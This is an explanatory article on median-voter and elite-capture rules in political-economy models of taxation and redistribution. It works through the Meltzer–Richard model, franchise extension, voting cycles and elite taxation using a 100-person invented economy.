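# Median-voter and elite-capture rules in models of taxation and public spending

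## Voting rules, elites and a simple model of taxes

Median-voter and elite-capture rules are two aggregation rules used in political economy, the field in which economists and political scientists study how governments choose policies. An aggregation rule is the part of a model that turns people's different preferences into one policy. Models of taxation and public spending need such a rule because people disagree about taxes, which move money from some of them to others, yet a country ends up with one tax system.

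The median-voter rule ranks voters by the tax rate they want, which usually means ranking them by income, and the policy is the one the middle voter prefers. Under an elite-capture rule, a small group sets the policy. This elite is usually the rich or large landowners, who may rule openly or control an elected government from behind the scenes.

A model of taxation needs a rule for choosing policy when people disagree. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, point out that even people with identical tastes and incomes would disagree, since each would like to tax everyone else heavily and keep all the proceeds. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that if people may hold any preferences at all, then under weak conditions the only procedure that always yields coherent choices is to let one person dictate. To give a definite answer about taxes,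 a model therefore has to limit the policies on offer and specify who holds power.

### Power in law and power in fact

Acemoglu and Robinson define political power as a group's ability to get the policies it favours despite resistance from other groups, and they distinguish two sources of it. The first, de jure power, comes from political institutions such as a constitution or an electoral law. In their example, Britain's Labour Party made the key decisions of its day because it had won a general election. The franchise, the set of people the law allows to vote, is the plainest instance of de jure power.

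De facto power is whatever a group can do regardless of the law. The book introduces it through Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, where the stronger of two people eats the only fruit. *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence*, an article by the same pair from the same year, widens the idea from brute force to collective action, lobbying and bribery. Money and employment can also give people de facto power. A landowner whose workers fear dismissal if they vote against the landowner's wishes has de facto power over the result, although each worker's ballot counts as much as the landowner's.

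The decisive voter is the person whose preferred policy becomes the actual policy. If the law allows only the rich to vote, the decisive voter is rich by law. If everybody votes, a rich person may still be decisive in effect, which Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, call captured democracy. We can use one tax model under every rule by working out which rate each person wants and then whose rate prevails.

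### The tax model

Each person has an income y, and mean income is ȳ. The government levies a flat tax at rate τ on all incomes and pays the revenue back as a lump-sum transfer, the same amount to everyone. Some income disappears on the way. Acemoglu and Robinson borrow the economist Arthur Okun's image of a leaky bucket: administration eats part of the money, and, more important, people work and invest less when the tax takes more of what they earn. The model gathers all the leaks into one function, C(τ), the share of mean income lost at tax rate τ. The transfer is then τȳ − C(τ)ȳ, and a person with income y ends up with

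(1 − τ)y + τȳ − C(τ)ȳ.

The first term is the person's own income after tax. The other two are the transfer. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) uses the same expression and assumes only that C is smooth, that it never falls as the tax rises, that it is convex (each further rise in the tax costs at least as much as the one before), and that the first small rise in the tax costs almost nothing.

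A convenient function with these properties is C(τ) = τ²/2. At a tax rate of 10% the economy loses half a percent of its income, at 40% it loses 8%, and at 100% it loses half. The slope is τ, so at a tax rate of 40% the economy loses about 40 cents of every extra dollar of tax.

The preferred tax rate of a given person is the one at which a small further rise would do that person neither good nor harm. Differentiating income after tax with respect to τ gives

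−y + ȳ − τȳ = 0, and so τ* = 1 − y/ȳ.

The second derivative, −ȳ, is negative, so this is a maximum. One more percentage point of tax costs a person 1% of their own income and brings in 1% of mean income, less the leak. Someone with a low income gives up little and receives a share of everyone's taxes, so they want the rate to rise until the leak cancels the gain from raising it further. Someone with exactly the mean income would break even if there were no leak, and since there is one, they want no tax. For people above the mean, the formula gives a negative rate, which would amount to charging everyone a fixed sum and handing it out in proportion to income. The model rules out negative rates, so their preferred rate is zero.

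### An invented economy

A fictitious economy of 100 people illustrates the algebra, with 35 poor people who earn 20 each, 55 middle-income people who earn 30 each, and 10 rich people who earn 265 each. Total income is 5,000, so the mean is 50. Ninety people earn less than the mean because the incomes of the ten rich people pull it up. Real income distributions are skewed in the same way, but less strongly.

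The poor prefer a tax rate of 1 − 20/50, or 60%, the middle group prefers 1 − 30/50, or 40%, and the rich prefer 0%. We can check these rates by looking at the effect of one extra point of tax. At a rate of 40%, another point costs a middle-group person 0.30 and raises the transfer by 0.50 × 0.6, which is also 0.30, so a higher rate would not benefit them. A rich person loses 2.65 from every point and never gets back more than 0.50.

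| Tax rate | Transfer | Poor | Middle | Rich | Mean after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 30 | 265 | 50 |
| 40% | 16 | 28 | 34 | 175 | 46 |
| 60% | 21 | 29 | 33 | 127 | 41 |

Raising the tax rate from 40% to 60% gains each poor person 1, but costs each middle person 1 and each rich person 48. Each vote counts the same however much the voter stands to gain or lose, but the ten rich people would pay a good deal in lobbying or bribes to avoid their loss. This is one reason to doubt that votes alone determine the tax rate.

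### Why the voter in the middle wins

Preferences over a tax rate are single-peaked if each person has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it in either direction. This is true in the tax model. With C(τ) = τ²/2, each person's after-tax income, plotted against the tax rate, is an upside-down parabola that peaks at their preferred rate (for the rich, it falls all the way from zero). So nobody prefers both 0% and 60% to 30%.

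If voters' preferences are single-peaked, the middle voter's favourite tax rate wins every pairwise vote. Against any higher rate, it is supported by the middle voter and everyone whose favourite is lower, who together form a majority, because the higher rate is further from what each of them wants. The same reasoning applies against any lower rate, with the majority made up of the middle voter and everyone whose favourite is higher.

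Black (1948), in *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making*, set out the median voter theorem for a committee with an odd number of members, n, who vote on motions that lie along a line. The winning motion is the "median optimum", the favourite of member (n + 1)/2 when members are ordered by their favourite motions. Congleton (2002), in *The Median Voter Model*, finds no clear statement of the theorem before about 1950, although majority voting is ancient.

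In the invented economy, 40% beats 60% by 65 votes to 35 and beats 0% by 90 to 10. It wins easily because the middle group is a majority by itself. Congleton's example is a better test. Three friends, who would like to spend $5, $10 and $20 respectively, are choosing a restaurant. The $10 restaurant beats either of the others by two votes to one, though it is the first choice of only one friend.

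Congleton also separates two versions of the theorem. In the weak form, the median voter is always on the winning side. In the strong form, the median voter gets exactly the policy they want. If the only options on the ballot are 0% and 60%, the middle group votes for 60%, which gives them 33 rather than 30, and 60% wins by 90 to 10. The median voters are on the winning side but don't get the 40% they prefer. The strong form needs an open agenda, in which anybody may propose another option.

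In most countries, voters elect a government, which then sets the tax rate. Anthony Downs extended the median-voter result to elections in 1957, building on Harold Hotelling's 1929 remark about shops and political parties. Suppose that two parties care only about winning and that voters can rely on their promises. If one party offers 60% and the other 50%, the second wins by 65 to 35. The loser can then offer 45%, and its rival can respond with 40%, the median voter's preferred rate. No other rate can beat 40%, so both parties end up promising it.

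CORE Econ's *Political preferences and electoral competition*, a textbook chapter, gives the Indian state of Kerala as an example of parties with similar policies. Power has changed hands there seven times since the first elected Communist-led government, but the emphasis on education, health and other public services has stayed almost the same. This fits Downs's model, but it would also fit if no party dared to close schools and clinics once they existed.

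Acemoglu and Robinson call this picture of democracy "only a crude approximation to reality". Parties rarely bind themselves to a policy, and many of their leaders want more than office. CORE Econ adds two complications that affect who is decisive. First, people who don't vote drop out of the ranking, so the median shifts towards those who do. In the invented economy this happens to make no difference, because if all 35 poor people abstained, the middle voter among the remaining 65 would still earn 30. Second, campaign money is more damaging, because parties that need donations move their platforms towards the donors. De facto power then changes the result without any change in the franchise.

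The theorem also requires the options to lie on a single line. Suppose three equal groups vote on how to divide a fund of 90. A split of 60, 30 and 0 loses to one of 0, 60 and 30, because the second and third groups gain. That split loses to one of 30, 0 and 60, which loses to the first split, so every split can be outvoted by another. Single-peaked preferences over a tax rate prevent this, because people who want a lower tax than the median voter and people who want a higher one never both prefer the same alternative to the median voter's choice.

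For policies with several dimensions, *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions under which the mean voter's favourite cannot lose if a challenger needs 64% of the votes. This guarantee is weaker than Black's, which applies to simple majority voting. The model assumes a flat tax and an equal transfer largely to keep the policy choice one-dimensional.

### Tax levels, spending and inequality

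In the tax model, the level of taxes, what the government spends them on, and how unequal incomes end up all move together, because the revenue can only be returned to people in equal shares. Outside that model they can move separately, but arguments about democracy and redistribution, meaning the reduction of income differences through taxes and transfers, often treat them as one thing.

A low tax rate alone does not show whether the rich control the government or the median voter fears that money will leave the country. In the invented economy, the tax rate is 40% if the median voter decides and 0% if the rich do. But if taxation were four times as costly, with C(τ) = 2τ², the same median voter would want a rate of only 10%. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the threat of capital flight lowers the median voter's preferred rate by raising C(τ).

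How the revenue is spent matters as much as the tax rate. At 40%, the invented economy has 1,600 to distribute after the leak. If everyone gets an equal share, each poor person ends up with 28 and each rich person with 175. If the ten rich people keep all of it, an extreme case of targeted spending (spending that benefits only one group), they end up with 319 each, the middle group with 18 and the poor with 12. At the same 40% rate, incomes are then far more unequal than with no tax at all. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a milder version, in which an elite cannot keep taxes low but can direct the spending, for instance to elite universities instead of primary schools.

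In CORE Econ's version of the model, however, everyone benefits equally from a public service and pays for it in proportion to income. Poorer voters then want more of the service than richer ones, as they do with cash transfers.

Inequality depends on more than the government's budget. Acemoglu and colleagues point to South Africa, where income differences widened after apartheid ended in 1994, partly because black workers could enter occupations with a greater spread of earnings. More inequality also doesn't always lead to a higher tax when the median voter decides. They compare two societies, each with three groups of equal size and a mean income of 4. In the first, the groups earn 2, 3 and 7, so the median voter earns less than the mean and, with the cost function τ²/2, wants a tax of 25%. In the second, the groups earn 0, 4 and 8, which is more unequal, but the median voter earns the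 mean and wants no tax.

In the best-known use of the tax model, Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard's 1981 theory, the tax rate depends on the gap between the decisive voter's income and the mean. Using data on 184 countries from 1960 to 2010, Acemoglu and colleagues found that democracy was reliably associated with higher tax revenue as a share of national income but had no robust effect on inequality.

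## Results when the median voter decides

Early models of voting on taxes took people's incomes as fixed and predicted far too much redistribution. Snyder (1985) points to work by Duncan Foley in which a majority vote leads to a marginal tax rate of 100% and equal incomes after tax, which Snyder considers implausible. The invented economy gives the same result if taxation has no cost. The ninety people below the mean gain from every extra point of tax, so they vote for 100%, which leaves everyone with 50.

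### Romer and Roberts

Two papers from the 1970s accounted for people working less when taxes take more of their pay. *Individual welfare, majority voting, and the properties of a linear income tax* (Romer, 1975) kept the flat tax and the equal transfer but let people choose their hours.

This is a problem for the median voter theorem, because preferences over the tax rate may no longer be single-peaked. Someone with a modest wage who works when taxes are low is hurt by each tax increase until working is no longer worthwhile. After that, the person has no wages to tax and benefits from any further increase that raises the transfer. Such a voter could prefer both 0% and 70% to 40%.

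Roberts (1977), in *Voting over income tax schedules*, found a weaker condition that still makes the median voter decisive. The ranking of people by income must stay the same whatever tax they choose. Then if someone prefers the higher of two tax rates, so does everyone poorer, and if someone prefers the lower rate, so does everyone richer. Economists now call this property single crossing. Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, showed that several earlier conditions either imply it or are equivalent to it.

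In the tax model, moving from a rate of 0% to 60% costs a person 60% of their income and brings in a transfer of 21, so people who earn less than 35 gain and people who earn more lose. For any two tax rates, there is an income level that separates the people who prefer one rate from those who prefer the other. More than half of the electorate is always on the median voter's side of that level, so the median voter's favourite rate beats any other in a majority vote.

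### The Meltzer–Richard model

In *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981), Meltzer and Richard used these results to explain why taxes had grown for a century in countries such as Britain and the United States. They measured the size of government by the share of income it redistributes.

In their model each person has one unit of time to divide between work and leisure, and a productivity x, which is what they would earn by working all the time. Someone who works a share n of the time earns xn and consumes (1 − τ)xn + r, where τ is the tax rate and r is the transfer. Nobody saves, and the government provides no public goods.

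People work until the consumption they would gain from working more is worth no more to them than the leisure they would give up. A higher tax weakens the motive to work because each hour brings home less and the larger transfer reduces the need to earn. People whose productivity is below a certain threshold stop working and live on the transfer. This threshold rises with the tax rate, so a higher rate leads more people to choose not to work.

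The government has to balance its budget, so the transfer must equal the revenue per head, τȳ. Only one transfer does this at each tax rate, because a larger one would reduce work and therefore revenue, and a smaller one would leave a surplus. Voters therefore choose the whole programme when they choose the rate. Meltzer and Richard also show that if people want more consumption as they get richer, more productive people earn at least as much as less productive ones at every tax rate. Roberts's result needs this fixed ranking.

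The decisive voter, whose income is y_d, then picks the tax rate at which

ȳ + τ(dȳ/dτ) − y_d = 0.

This condition differs from the one in the tax model only in its second term, where the fall in the incomes that the government taxes replaces the assumed leak, −τȳ. This term is negative. Voters who don't work want the rate that yields the largest transfer, and that rate is always below 100%. A voter's preferred rate falls as their productivity rises, and it reaches zero at average productivity.

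The main prediction concerns m, the ratio of mean income to the decisive voter's income. It is easiest to see in a special case where a person's satisfaction is consumption minus n²/2. People then work n = x(1 − τ), so everyone's income shrinks in proportion to the share they keep after tax. Substituting this into the condition above gives

τ = (m − 1)/(2m − 1).

The tax rate is 17% when mean income is 1.25 times the decisive voter's and 33% when it is twice the decisive voter's. The rate rises with this ratio because, as in the tax model, poorer voters give up less for each extra percentage point of tax. It never exceeds 50%, the rate at which revenue peaks.

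Meltzer and Richard derive the same direction of effect by assuming that mean income responds to the tax and the transfer with constant elasticities (a 1% change in either has a fixed percentage effect on mean income). They expect the result to hold under small departures from that assumption. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2006), in *Fairness and Direct Democracy*, are more sceptical of its generality, remarking that few people realise that the link between inequality and redistribution follows from the special case just worked through.

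Meltzer and Richard gave two reasons why the decisive voter had become poorer relative to mean income. Countries dropped income and property requirements for voting, and public pensions created a growing number of retired voters who gain from taxes on wages. Their theory also explains why people complain about an unchanging tax rate, since almost everyone except the decisive voter would prefer a different one.

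The model is static, although it was meant to explain the growth of government. *A Distributional Theory of Government Growth* (Strulik, 2004) adds capital, which rich people own and which makes workers more productive. In a poor country the median voter, a worker, wants a low tax because investment will raise wages a great deal. As capital accumulates, a higher tax sacrifices less growth, so the same voter wants a larger welfare state. At every stage, a poorer median voter still means a higher tax.

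Evidence on the theory has been mixed from the start. Meltzer and Richard found support for it in forty years of US data, but *Does the median voter model explain the size of government* found little in data on US states from 1979 to 1991.

### Widening the vote

The firmest result in this literature is that when a country lowers the income required to vote, the tax rate rises or stays the same. The new voters are all poorer than the existing ones, so the median income among voters falls. Acemoglu and colleagues state this result as a proposition and add that after-tax incomes end up closer to their mean. They don't claim that people are better off on average, because the cost of taxation reduces the mean.

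| Who votes | Number of voters | Decisive voter | Tax rate | Poor | Middle | Rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich only | 10 | Rich | 0% | 20 | 30 | 265 |
| Rich and middle | 65 | Middle | 40% | 28 | 34 | 175 |
| Everyone | 100 | Middle | 40% | 28 | 34 | 175 |

In the invented economy, the tax reaches 40% as soon as the middle group can vote, and it stays there when the 35 poor people can vote too. The poor gain 8 each when the middle group gets the vote and nothing more when they get it themselves.

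The number of new voters therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect. If the country enfranchised nine people from the middle group, the ten rich voters would still outnumber them and the tax would stay at zero. Enfranchising two more would give the middle group a majority and raise the tax to 40%. Real incomes don't fall into three distinct groups, so the tax would change more gradually, but it would still stay at zero as long as the median voter earned more than the mean.

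The proposition covers only extensions of the vote to poorer people. If a country enfranchised a group with the same income distribution as the existing voters, the median income and the tax would not change. The proposition also assumes that the new voters turn out and that policy follows the new median voter's preference.

The same reasoning applies to any policy that can be set higher or lower and on which people disagree according to what they own. Acemoglu and colleagues apply it to rules that stop farm workers from leaving the land. These rules hold down wages and raise landowners' rents, so voters with little land want them weakened, and extending the vote to more people weakens them.

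### Inequality and the tax rate

In the Meltzer–Richard model, a more unequal country can vote for a lower tax than a more equal one. The franchise result does not rule this out, because it compares two electorates within one society. The two three-group societies in the last section are an example. The Gini coefficient runs from 0 when all incomes are equal to 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.44 for the society with incomes of 0, 4 and 8, and 0.28 for the one with incomes of 2, 3 and 7. Only the more equal society votes for a tax, which leaves it with incomes of about 2.4, 3.1 and 6.1.

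The median voter's preferred tax depends on the ratio of mean income to their own, and inequality can rise without raising that ratio. In the invented economy, if each rich person earned 365 instead of 265, the mean would rise to 60 and the middle group would want a tax of 50%. If instead each poor person's income fell from 20 to 10, the mean would drop to 46.5 and the middle group would want a tax of only 35%. Both changes make the economy more unequal, but the second lowers the tax even though the poor need the transfer more.

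Dhami and al-Nowaihi trace this to the assumption that voters care only about their own incomes. They show that if voters also dislike being better or worse off than others, the median voter may respond to more poverty by choosing more redistribution.

To predict that higher inequality raises taxes, economists need an extra assumption about the shape of the income distribution. Acemoglu and colleagues mention two that work. One is to measure inequality by the gap between mean and median income, which makes the claim true almost by definition. The other is to assume that incomes follow a log-normal distribution, a common approximation in which the logarithm of income follows a bell curve. The ratio of mean to median income then rises with the spread of incomes, and so does the tax.

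### Spending on one group

In the models so far, the government has had to return its revenue in equal shares. If the majority can choose who gets the money, the poor can lose from democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues add a second transfer that goes only to the middle class, and call the result the "Modified Director's Law". In 1970 the economist George Stigler attributed the original law to his colleague Aaron Director: democracies take from both the rich and the poor to benefit the middle class.

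In the invented economy the middle group has 55 votes out of 100 and can pass whatever it likes. If it keeps all the revenue, each member receives the revenue per head divided by 0.55, and ends up with

30(1 − τ) + (50/0.55)(τ − τ²/2).

This is largest when 1 − τ = 0.55 × 30/50 = 0.33, which is the middle group's share of total income. The tax is therefore 67%, compared with 40% when everyone shared the transfer. Each middle person has about 50, each rich person has 87, and each poor person has 6.6, a third of what they had with no tax.

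The Gini coefficient nevertheless falls, from 0.47 with no tax to 0.34, because the tax takes so much from the rich. With the equal transfer and a 40% tax, it is 0.31. The Gini can therefore fall even when the poorest become much worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues show that it can also rise if the poor are numerous and the rich are not very much richer. If the rich in this example had earned 90 instead of 265, the Gini would have risen slightly.

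Mayoral and Esteban (2019), in *A politico-economic model of public expenditure and income taxation*, compared taxes paid with benefits in kind, such as schooling and health care, for five income groups in the UK between 2011 and 2013. Groups that paid less tax received more benefits, roughly 14 pence above the average for every pound their tax fell below the average. This is the opposite of Director's Law, which holds that public spending mainly benefits the middle class, but the data cover only one country over two years and exclude cash benefits.

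### When nothing wins

The middle group gets the policy it wants in the invented economy only because it is a majority by itself. If there were instead 45 poor people, 45 middle-income people and 10 rich people, no group would be a majority. The mean income would still be 50 if each rich person earned 275.

| Policy | Poor (45 votes) | Middle (45 votes) | Rich (10 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 20 | 30 | 275 |
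| 40%, shared equally | 28 | 34 | 181 |
| 10%, all to the middle group | 18 | 38 | 248 |

The equal transfer beats no tax by 90 votes to 10. It loses by 55 to 45 to the small tax that benefits the middle group, because the rich would rather pay 10% than 40%. But the small tax loses to no tax, again by 55 to 45, because the poor and the rich both pay it and receive nothing. The votes form a cycle, so whoever decides when voting stops can choose the policy.

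As with the fund of 90 in the last section, the options don't lie on a single line, because voters are choosing both how much to tax and who gets the money. A graduated income tax raises the same problem, since each bracket is a separate choice. Berliant and Boyer (2022) conclude in *Politics and Income Taxes* that with so many choices we shouldn't expect any tax schedule to beat all the others. Flat taxes avoid the problem but are less realistic. Another approach is to assume that parties are uncertain about voters' other loyalties. Parties then settle on a policy even when they can offer many different transfers, but Berliant and Boyer point out that once the uncertainty is gone, a majority would generally prefer some other tax system to the one that won.

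Studying changes to an existing tax system is more promising. Bierbrauer and Boyer (2017) prove a median voter theorem for reforms in which the change in people's tax bills either only rises or only falls with income. Majorities will support lower marginal rates (the tax on the next unit of income) below the median income and higher ones above it. The median voter's tax bill depends only on the rates that apply up to their own income, so they gain from a cut there, and a rise further up does not affect their bill. They add that if the country started with no taxes, lower taxes on the poor would win a majority but would not improve welfare.

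Voting cycles may also be rarer in practice than in theory. Carroll, Dolmas and Young (2018), in *The Politics of Flat Taxes*, computed votes over several flat taxes at once and typically found a single winner.

### Public schools and private ones

Epple and Romano (1996), in *Ends against the middle*, studied majority voting on the quality of a public service, such as schooling, that people can also buy privately. A rich family that uses a private school wants low spending on public schools, since it pays taxes for them and gets nothing. If public schools were very good, the same family might switch to them and want them to be even better. Its preferences have two peaks, so the median voter theorem no longer applies directly.

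In one of the two cases Epple and Romano distinguish, a winning policy always exists and the voter with the median income is decisive. We should expect this if richer families want less public spending anyway, as in CORE Econ's model. The families who go private already wanted lower spending, so their leaving doesn't change who the median voter is.

In the other case, families want better schools as they get richer, until they are rich enough to leave the public system. Lower spending is then favored by the poor, who need the money for other things, and the rich, who have left. If the richest 10% use private schools, they and the poorest 40% make up half of the electorate, so the decisive family is at the 40th percentile of income rather than the 50th. In the invented economy, the 35 poor and 10 rich people have 45 votes, so the middle group still decides. If six middle families also went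 private, those who want lower spending would have a majority of 51.

The argument depends on poor families wanting to spend less than middle-income ones, which is far from certain when poor families pay a small share of the cost. It also leaves open whether any policy wins, because Epple and Romano's condition for the second case is necessary for a stable outcome but not sufficient.

The results change if families can buy more of a service, such as health care, to supplement what the government provides, instead of having to leave the public system. In a companion article, Epple and Romano (1996) show that a majority prefers such a mixed system to a purely private or purely public one. The decisive voter again has the median income or a lower one, depending on preferences.

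The relationship between inequality and taxes may also depend on how easily people can buy private substitutes for public services. In Mayoral and Esteban's model, more inequality goes with higher marginal tax rates when substitutes are hard to buy, and with lower rates when they are easy to buy. They found the same pattern in data on up to 131 countries.

### Insurance against losing a job

Many public benefits go to people who have lost their earnings, and voters may support these benefits for the same reason they buy insurance. Moene and Wallerstein (2001), in *Inequality, Social Insurance, and Redistribution*, built a model in which voters want welfare spending both as redistribution and as insurance. In the model, more inequality raises support for benefits that go to people with jobs and lowers support for benefits that go to people without earnings.

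The first half of this is the Meltzer–Richard result again. The second half comes from two opposing motives. If inequality lowers the median voter's income relative to the mean, insurance becomes a better bargain for that voter because richer people pay more of the cost. But a poorer voter also finds it harder to give up some current pay for protection against a bad year that may never come.

Whether a poorer voter wants a higher or lower tax can depend on aversion to risk. Suppose that every worker has a 10% chance of losing their job, and that a flat tax on wages pays an equal benefit to everyone out of work, with no revenue lost. Let satisfaction from consumption c be −1/c, so that losing a unit of consumption matters far more when little is left. A voter who earns 80% of the mean wage then prefers a tax of 9.0%, and one who earns 60% prefers 7.9%. If satisfaction is instead the logarithm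 of c, which implies less aversion to risk, both prefer exactly 10%. With still less aversion to risk, the poorer voter prefers the higher tax.

Moene and Wallerstein's argument therefore depends on voters being quite risk-averse. If they are, a country that becomes more unequal could increase wage subsidies while cutting unemployment benefit, and a statistic that combines the two would change very little.

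### Expecting to be richer

Taxes last for years, so people who are poor today may oppose redistribution if they expect to be richer later. Benabou and Ok (1998), in *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution*, call this the POUM hypothesis, from "prospect of upward mobility". They worked out when a majority can rationally hold such expectations, even though not everybody can end up above average.

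It can work if expected future income is a concave function of present income, so that each extra unit earned today adds less to what a person can expect tomorrow. Suppose that in the invented economy expected income is proportional to the square root of today's income, and the mean stays at 50. The poor can then expect 36, the middle group 44 and the rich 131. People who earn between about 39 and 50 today are below the mean but can expect to be above it in future. If people were voting on a tax that applied only to future incomes, the middle group would want a rate of 12% instead of 40%. Future incomes can still be just as unequal as today's, because luck will scatter people around these expectations.

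Benabou and Ok constructed an example with US numbers in which, at any time, three-quarters of families are poorer than average but two-thirds expect their future incomes to be above the mean. Those two-thirds want low taxes for all later generations.

Checchi and Filippin (2003) tested the hypothesis in a laboratory, varying the shape of the mobility process, the amount of mobility, the degree of inequality and whether subjects knew their own income. Subjects behaved as the hypothesis predicts. This is evidence that people can reason this way when an experimenter tells them the odds, but voters have to guess their own odds and could easily be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

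The hypothesis also depends on conditions that may not hold in practice. The tax has to stay in place for a long time. If voters can change it every few years, the middle group has reason to vote for a high tax now and reconsider when it gets rich. Voters also must not be too averse to risk, since people who may rise may also fall, and taxes and transfers cushion the fall. In their 1998 version, Benabou and Ok concluded that the effect was significant in US data on family incomes. The journal version, *Social Mobility and the Demand for Redistribution* (2001), concludes that in recent US data the demand for social insurance probably outweighs it.

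## Results when a ruling elite sets policy

When only the rich can vote, the tax in the hypothetical economy is zero, as long as everyone would get an equal share of any revenue. A ruling elite usually controls the budget as well as the tax rate, and if it can keep the revenue, it wants a higher tax than the median voter does.

### Taxes that the rich want

Suppose the ten rich people divide all the revenue among themselves. Each then ends up with

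265(1 − τ) + (50/0.1)(τ − τ²/2).

A rich person's income after taxes and transfers is largest when 1 − τ = 0.1 × 265/50 = 0.53, so the rich want a tax of 47%, compared with the median voter's 40%. A 47% tax leaves each rich person with about 320, up from 265 with no tax, while each middle person has 15.9 and each poor person has 10.6. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.47 with no tax to 0.64.

The same calculation works for any group that keeps all the revenue. If the group makes up a share p of the population and each member earns y, its best tax rate is τ = 1 − py/ȳ, or one minus its share of total income. Raising the tax by one percentage point brings in 1 − τ percent of total income after the leak, and the group itself pays py/ȳ percent of total income. At the best rate, these two amounts are equal.

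| Group in power | Share of total income | Tax if everyone shares the revenue | Tax if the group keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 14% | 60% | 86% |
| Middle | 33% | 40% | 67% |
| Rich | 53% | 0% | 47% |

So a high tax doesn't show that the majority is in control. The formula also implies that a richer ruling group takes less in tax, because it bears more of the damage. The economist Mancur Olson called this stake in the whole economy an "encompassing interest". A ruling clique with no taxable income would not have this stake, and neither would a rich elite that exempted itself from the tax.

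### Taxing other producers

Acemoglu's *Modeling Inefficient Institutions* (2006) describes an elite that taxes other people's businesses and leaves its own alone. Elite and middle-class business owners hire from the same pool of workers. Firms have a maximum size, so the elite can't employ everybody. Acemoglu distinguishes three motives for taxing the middle class: to raise revenue, to make labour and other inputs cheaper, and to keep rivals weak.

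Middle-class owners invest less as the tax rate τ rises. If labour and capital matter equally in production, the owners' output is proportional to 1 − τ, and tax revenue is proportional to τ(1 − τ). An elite that wanted only revenue would therefore set the tax at 50%, where revenue peaks.

The wage that middle-class firms can afford to pay is proportional to (1 − τ)², where τ is the tax rate they face, so a 50% tax cuts the market wage to a quarter of its untaxed level. The elite's own firms pay that lower wage, so the elite would want to tax middle-class firms as heavily as possible even if the revenue were thrown away. If each group's firms employ half the workers and the elite gets all the revenue, the best rate for the elite is 67%. At that rate, revenue is 11% below its peak and the wage is a ninth of its untaxed level.

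Governments can also hold wages down through policies other than taxes and transfers. Acemoglu and colleagues note that before 1994, South Africa's white-minority government restricted where black people could live and which jobs they could take, partly to reduce their wages. Most of this would not show up in a measure of taxes and transfers.

The third motive arises when a richer middle class is more likely to take power. The elite then gains from making the middle class poorer, whatever the effect on revenue or wages, and again sets the tax rate above the revenue-maximizing level.

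A better tax system may lead an elite to do less harm, because the elite can collect money directly instead of holding wages down. In the example, the elite would choose a tax of 75% rather than 67% if half the revenue were lost before reaching it. But Acemoglu (2010), in *Institutions, Factor Prices and Taxation*, warns that a stronger state also makes power more worth fighting for, which gives the elite more reason to weaken its rivals.

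An elite's motives also affect whether it would accept a legal limit on the taxes it sets. Owners will build fewer factories if they expect the government to raise taxes afterwards. An elite that wants revenue can therefore gain from a limit that owners believe in, but an elite that wants cheap labour or weak rivals does not, because it wants other owners to invest less.

### Blocking new firms

If the ruling group owns all the firms, a tax on output falls on its own members. Acemoglu's *Oligarchic Versus Democratic Societies* (2008) compares an oligarchy of this kind with a democracy in which workers are the majority. Anybody can work for a wage or run a firm. Some people are much better at running firms than others, but their ability changes over time, so the best owner today may be mediocre later. The government taxes output and returns the revenue in equal transfers. It can also make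 opening a new firm more costly, for example through paperwork, which raises no revenue. Above a certain tax rate, owners hide their output.

In the democracy, workers choose the highest tax rate at which owners still declare their output, because they vote after owners have invested. They set no barrier to new firms, since more firms competing for workers means higher wages. Only able people run firms, and output is constant but lower than it would be without the tax.

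In the oligarchy, owners choose a tax of zero and make it so expensive to open a firm that no outsider does. Without competition from newcomers, the wage falls to zero in this stark model. Existing owners keep their firms whether or not they still run them well.

Suppose that a mediocre owner produces half as much as an able one, that a fifth of the population is able at any time, and that an able person has a 10% chance of becoming mediocre each period. The democracy's tax is 20%, and labour and capital again matter equally in production. Output is 100 when all owners are able and pay no tax.

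| Period | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oligarchy | 100 | 87 | 78 | 68 | 60 |
| Democracy | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The oligarchy is richer at first, and the democracy overtakes it in period 6. If mediocre owners produced 90% as much as able ones, the oligarchy's output would settle at 92 and the democracy would never catch up. The democracy would also never catch up if its tax were 50%, which would hold its output at 50. Which regime does better in the long run therefore depends on how heavily democracies tax and how much output varies with who runs the firms. A new technology favours the democracy, because people who are good at using it can set up firms there.

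Acemoglu illustrates the argument with the Caribbean plantation colonies and the northeastern United States. The Caribbean was among the richest places in the world in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when planters had good reason to invest in sugar. It fell behind from the late eighteenth century, when the best opportunities were in industry and commerce and planters had no interest in letting new groups into business. The timing fits the argument, but the two places also differed in slavery, climate and crops, so the comparison can't show that barriers to entry caused the divergence.

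The early advantage of oligarchy is also less certain than the table suggests. It depends on the assumptions that the first owners were good at business and that a ruling elite distorts the economy only by blocking entry. If the elite got its position by fighting, its firms may be badly run from the start. A ruling group that also used its power to coerce workers could do more damage than a democratic tax even in period 0.

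### When an elite pays for public goods

Elites also benefit from roads, courts and armies, so they don't always spend the revenue on themselves. *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (Muñoz-Sobrado 2025) uses Besley and Persson's model of this choice, in which institutions require rulers to give citizens σ dollars for every dollar they take for themselves. The rulers therefore keep 1/(1 + σ) of each dollar they divert from public goods. If σ is 0.25, they keep 80 cents, so they will pay for public goods only if a dollar of public spending is worth more than 80 cents to them. If institutions required equal treatment, with σ equal to 1, the threshold would be 50 cents.

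Besley and Persson use this choice to explain why some states can collect taxes and others can't. Fiscal capacity, the ability to raise revenue, requires officials, records and enforcement that a government has to build in advance. Today's rulers gain from building this capacity if future revenue will go to public goods whoever is in power. If the revenue will go to whoever rules, they gain only if they expect to stay in power. Rulers who expect to lose power have reason to leave the state weak, because their successors would use its fiscal capacity against them.

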